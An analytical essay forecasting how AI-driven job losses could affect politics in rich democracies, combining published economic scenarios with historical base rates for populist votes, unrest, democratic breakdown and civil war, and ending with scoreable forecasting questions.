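Any forecast of how AI job losses will affect politics depends on how large the losses are, and published estimates differ widely. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled the American economy up to 2030. In their model, AI takes over part of the work of managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, and the people it displaces look for jobs in other occupations. Unemployment rises because changing occupations, for example from software engineer to electrician, takes time.

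Unemployment in 2030 would be 3.8 percent without AI, 3.9 percent in the modest scenario, 4.6 percent in the middle one and 11.9 percent in the extreme one, where AI affects about half of the tasks that knowledge workers did in 2025. Unemployment also depends on how quickly employers cut pay, reaching 15.2 percent if they are very slow to do so. If pay adjusts at once, unemployment is only 3.1 percent, but knowledge workers earn 42 percent less than they would have without AI. A forecast based only on unemployment would miss that drop in pay.

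Anthropic, which sells AI, published the model. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who commented on a draft saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understates what the data already show.

Economists expect smaller effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), the median economist expected 5 percent unemployment in 2030, or 6 percent if AI progress is rapid, meaning that AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, before most of this year's advances in AI, so they might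 give a higher figure now.

These unemployment forecasts leave out people who stop looking for work. Under rapid progress, the economists expected 59.1 percent of American adults to be in the labour force in 2030, compared with 61.0 percent in their main forecast. Together with the extra percentage point of unemployment, that means about 6.5 million fewer people in work, compared with about 1.6 million if only the higher unemployment rate is counted.

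Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is far more pessimistic. He suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years, as cited by Karger and colleagues. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. The headline overstates the disagreement, because McCrory was describing the present while Amodei was talking about what could happen in the future.

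The timing of job losses may matter as much as their number. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimates that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers, or about 15 million Americans over a decade, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. A rough formula converts this into unemployment:

extra unemployment = share of workers displaced per year × years each takes to find a new job

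In a survey by Korinek and colleagues, the median American expected displaced workers to need about eight months to find a job. If the losses are spread evenly over ten years, they add 0.9 × 8/12 = 0.6 points to unemployment. If half come in a single year, they add 4.5 × 8/12 = 3 points. Briggs found that such bunching is normal. The share of Americans in routine jobs held steady while the economy grew, then fell sharply in recessions and did not recover afterwards.

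In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) expects painful changes of occupation spread over years or decades, but no lasting mass unemployment. He also expects recessions to remain the main cause of high unemployment.

The forecast below uses three scenarios, in which AI adds about 1, 3 or 10 percentage points to the American unemployment rate by the end of 2031, from a starting rate of 4.0 percent in November 2026.

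| AI adds | Unemployment in 2031 | Published estimate close to this | Closest past case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5% | Middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues (+0.8) | Ordinary recession |
| 3 points | 7% | Half of Goldman's displacement in one year | Deep slump without a financial crisis |
| 10 points | 14% | Extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues (+8.1, or +11.4 if pay is slow to fall) | Southern Europe after 2008, in part |

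### From base rates to a forecast

This forecast is for a hypothetical rich, long-established democracy where populist parties win 20 percent of the vote, about what Alternative for Germany won in 2025. The estimate for each outcome is the base rate plus the effect from the closest past case. A second estimate uses only a third of that effect, to allow for publication bias.

The one-third figure is a rule of thumb. Estimates of how heat and crop prices affect conflict, and of how insecurity affects populism, shrank by roughly half to three quarters after new studies or corrections. These reductions don't strictly apply to other outcomes, but together they suggest that published effects are often two or three times too large.

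**Populist vote.** Funke and colleagues found that, since 1950, the far right's vote has been about 9 percent higher five years after an ordinary recession, and 29 percent higher after a deep slump without a financial crisis. Its vote averaged only about 6 percent before past crises, so it is unclear how these figures apply to a party that already has 20 percent. The gain could be proportional to the party's existing share of the vote, or it could be the same number of percentage points as before.

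| Gain in the populist vote, in points | AI adds 1 point | AI adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to a 20% vote | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| The same, cut to a third | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Same number of points as from a 6% vote | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| The same, cut to a third | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The choice between the two methods changes the forecast as much as the allowance for publication bias does, and sampling error adds more uncertainty than either. If the effect is proportional, the confidence interval for a deep slump runs from a 4-point decrease to a 16-point increase, so even the direction is uncertain.

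**Large-scale unrest.** Funke and colleagues counted about 1.2 incidents of unrest (strikes, riots and demonstrations) per country per year before financial crises. Ponticelli and Voth's estimates imply that each percentage point of lost growth increases unrest by about 3 percent. By a common rule of thumb, an extra point of unemployment goes with about two points of lost output. If all the losses came in one year, that year would have 6 percent more incidents in the 1-point scenario and 18 percent more in the 3-point scenario, or 2 and 6 percent after the cut. Even an 18 percent increase would add only about 0.2 incidents per country that year.

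But this calculation assumes that output falls when jobs disappear. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the economy grows 3.4 percentage points faster than it would without AI in the year before 2030, and the same formula then gives 10 percent less unrest. Nobody knows whether people protest because output falls or because jobs disappear, since the two have nearly always happened together. A banking crisis would lead to much more unrest than either estimate, because unrest more than doubled after past financial crises.

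**Democratic breakdown.** No democracy fell in the 736 country-years that Przeworski and Limongi observed above Argentina's 1975 income. Laplace's rule for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened adds one imaginary event and two imaginary years to the record. That gives 1/738, or 0.14 percent a year and 0.7 percent over five years. Including the years since 1990 would add Hungary and perhaps Turkey, but also about a thousand country-years without a breakdown, so the five-year estimate would stay close to 1 percent. Too few rich democracies have fallen to measure how economic shocks change this risk. If the 3-point scenario doubled it, the five-year risk would be about 1.4 percent, but the doubling is a guess.

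Gradual erosion is more likely than breakdown. The available base rate for erosion, about 4 percent every two years in V-Dem's data, is too unreliable to use here because it mixes rich democracies with poor ones and with dictatorships.

**Civil war.** Leaving aside Israel's wars in Gaza, no rich democracy since 1945 has had a civil war with 1,000 battle deaths in a year. Fewer than 500 people died in the worst year of the Northern Ireland conflict. The same rule gives a base rate of about 0.7 percent over five years, which is probably too high. Ciccone's crop-price estimate would raise the rate to 0.9 percent, but he found no such effect in the richer half of his sample.

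| Outcome | No AI shock | AI adds 1 point | AI adds 3 points | AI adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil war within five years | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Very low, but no number |
| Strikes, riots and demonstrations in the worst year | 1.2 | 2 to 6% more, or fewer if output rises | 6 to 18% more, and far more if banks fail | No number |
| Populist vote | 20% | +0.2 to +1.8 points | +0.6 to +5.8 points | No number |
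| Democratic breakdown within five years | About 1% | About 1% | 1 to 2%, partly a guess | No number |

The method fails in the last column, the one most people care about. The unrest formula would give 59 percent more incidents only if we treated AI as a 20 percent fall in output. But in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, output is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI.

Unemployment has risen by 10 points in rich democracies before, in Finland in the early 1990s and in Spain, Greece and Ireland after 2008. All four remained democracies and none had a civil war. But if each had faced a one-in-five risk of breakdown, there would still have been a 41 percent chance that all four survived, so their survival does not rule out a serious danger. Their election results differed too much to average usefully. Finland's populist party lost votes, while Greece's Syriza rose from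 under 5 percent in 2009 to 36 percent in January 2015. In all four countries, banks needed rescuing and output fell, and many of the lost jobs later came back.

### How AI differs from past shocks

Farmers and factory workers lost most from the shocks that researchers have studied, but AI mainly threatens office workers. Leicht points out in *AI & Jobs* that the most exposed Americans are young and urban, and such voters lean Democratic. He expects Democrats to campaign against AI over job losses, and Republicans to advertise the manual jobs that data centres create. If he is right, the table may overstate the far right's gains and understate those of left-wing populists. Urban graduates may also organise demonstrations more easily than workers scattered across small towns.

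The gap between winners and losers could also be much wider than in a recession. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, knowledge workers' pay in 2030 is 11.5 percent lower than it would be without AI, while other workers' pay is 34 percent higher. Those winners would have good reason to support the government, as computer users in Britain did. But unrest can still break out while the economy grows. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, note that real wages in Britain stagnated from 1790 to 1830 while output per worker rose rapidly. The Luddites broke machines during those decades, and the Swing riots began at the end of them. Those workers could not vote, but their example is still a reason to doubt the lower unrest estimates.

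Faster job losses probably cause a stronger political reaction. Chinese imports grew over a decade or more, which gave some workers time to retire or retrain. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so the change would happen within about two years. But voters may take longer to react. Exposure to Chinese imports had no visible effect on which party won House seats until 2010, so some of the response to AI could come after a five-year forecast ends.

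AI exposure is also more evenly spread than factory closures were. Fewer towns would lose their main employer, so fewer would suffer the local collapse in tax revenue and jobs that followed those closures. But a problem that affects every constituency could swing a national election more easily than one confined to furniture towns. This wider spread probably makes violence less likely, but its effect on votes could go either way.

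AI is also an easier target for blame than robots were. Many people blamed foreign competition or immigrants for job losses that robots caused, but companies openly cite AI when they lay people off, and data centres are large and close to where people live. Since some companies may be using AI as an excuse, anger at AI could grow faster than the job losses AI causes. The contrast between the two German banks that failed in 1931 suggests that such blame matters.

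Governments could have more money to compensate the losers than they do in a recession. Korinek and colleagues calculate that, in their extreme scenario, transfers worth about 9 percent of GDP would keep knowledge workers' income where it would have been without AI, and everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off. Those transfers would cost roughly as much as the American Social Security and Medicare programmes combined, and no government has ever paid so much to offset technological change. If AI replaced workers but made production only slightly cheaper, full compensation could take 84 percent of the economic gains.

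Help might not arrive even if the government has the money for it. Anthropic (2026) warns in a policy framework published in June that many American states run unemployment insurance on outdated systems, which took months to deliver emergency extensions during the pandemic. Of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, 72 percent supported a retraining programme, but the group put the chance that the United States would adopt it at only 10 percent. Judging by India's job guarantee and Britain's benefit cuts, the government's response could matter as much as the number of jobs lost.

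Nobody has measured how large any of these differences would be for AI, and some would raise the estimates while others would lower them. They justify widening every range in the table, but not confidently shifting any range up or down.

### States that no longer need workers

Kulveit and colleagues raise a problem that would undermine the base rates. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so they have practical reasons to keep those citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from AI companies and run much of its administration without people. Leaders would then lose less by ignoring the public, even if elections and courts formally survived. Protest would also lose force, because people without jobs can't disrupt the economy by going on strike.

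Irwin and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil instead of taxing their citizens' work. They write that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and spend heavily on their citizens. The Gulf states are better evidence that a government can keep people comfortable without giving them power. Norway, by contrast, grew rich on oil and remained democratic, probably because its democratic institutions were older than its oil industry.

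No past case fully tests the argument. Oil states still need soldiers, officials and millions of workers, many of them migrants. In every economic shock researchers have studied, the state still depended on the people who kept their jobs. The 736 years of democracy in rich countries also all come from places that needed their workers, so that record cannot show how safe democracy would be if the state no longer needed them.

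The argument probably applies to a later period than the forecast covers. Even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, workers receive 45 percent of national income in 2030, and their total earnings are almost the same as they would have been without AI. Governments would still have most of their usual reasons to care about workers. A nearer danger is that AI companies gain political influence. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* argues that the cost of training and running AI has concentrated capital and strengthened the technology sector's interest in regulatory capture, meaning control over the rules meant to restrain it. Such capture could weaken democracy even if few people lost their jobs.

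### Testing two public predictions

In *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis, Will the Public Explode*, Wilkins suggests that mass unemployment from AI could bring widespread social upheaval because millions of people would have nothing to lose. He quotes the political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who argues that AI "generates the structural conditions historically associated with the onset of political violence."

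Even if that is true, such conditions are a poor warning on their own. The model by Goldstone and colleagues identified dangerous conditions well, but only one in 14 of its warnings was followed by instability. The claim that people with nothing to lose will rebel is the opportunity-cost argument, and most of its support comes from poor countries. Mass unemployment in Spain after 2008 did not lead to rebellion. Wilkins's prediction also has no date, probability or definition of upheaval, so nobody could say afterwards whether it had come true.

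Veilleux-Lepage expects that as AI executives hire more guards, the risk will shift to researchers on open campuses, the electrical substations that supply the companies and local politicians who approved data centres. One angry person can carry out such an attack even without mass unemployment. According to Wilkins, a 20-year-old has already firebombed the San Francisco estate of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. This kind of violence is therefore a more credible risk than a general uprising, but unemployment data would hardly help to predict it.

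Bill Gates's prediction of about two decades of social and financial instability is too vague to have a base rate, and rich democracies have some unrest and financial trouble in most decades anyway. To make it informative, Gates would have to say which events he means and how much more common he expects them to become.

### Questions that can be scored

1. **Unrest in the United States.** In any calendar year from 2027 to 2031, will ACLED, a project that records protest and political violence, count at least twice as many violent demonstrations as its yearly average for 2022 to 2026? Forecasters should give one probability for the case in which unemployment averages 7 percent or more in at least one of those years, and another for the case in which it does not. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the unemployment rate, and the question closes on 31 March 2032. Someone who accepts the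 table above should give two fairly similar probabilities, unless they expect the high unemployment to come with a banking crisis.

2. **Votes in exposed places.** Between the 2024 and 2028 presidential elections, will the Republican share of the two-party vote change by at least two points more, in either direction, in the 100 counties that Muro and colleagues rank as most exposed to AI than in the country as a whole? The certified county results will settle this by 30 June 2029. A yes would not prove that AI caused the difference, since these counties also have unusually many office workers. A no would be evidence against a large local effect, though not against a national one.

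3. **Democratic breakdown.** Will V-Dem classify any member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as an autocracy for 2031 if it classified that country as a democracy for 2026? The dataset due in March 2032 will settle this. With about 35 eligible countries and a risk of 0.14 percent a year for each, the chance is about 21 percent without any AI shock. But Hungary and Turkey have both crossed that line since 2010, and a base rate taken from those years alone gives nearly 50 percent. A single breakdown by 2031 would therefore be weak evidence that AI was to blame.
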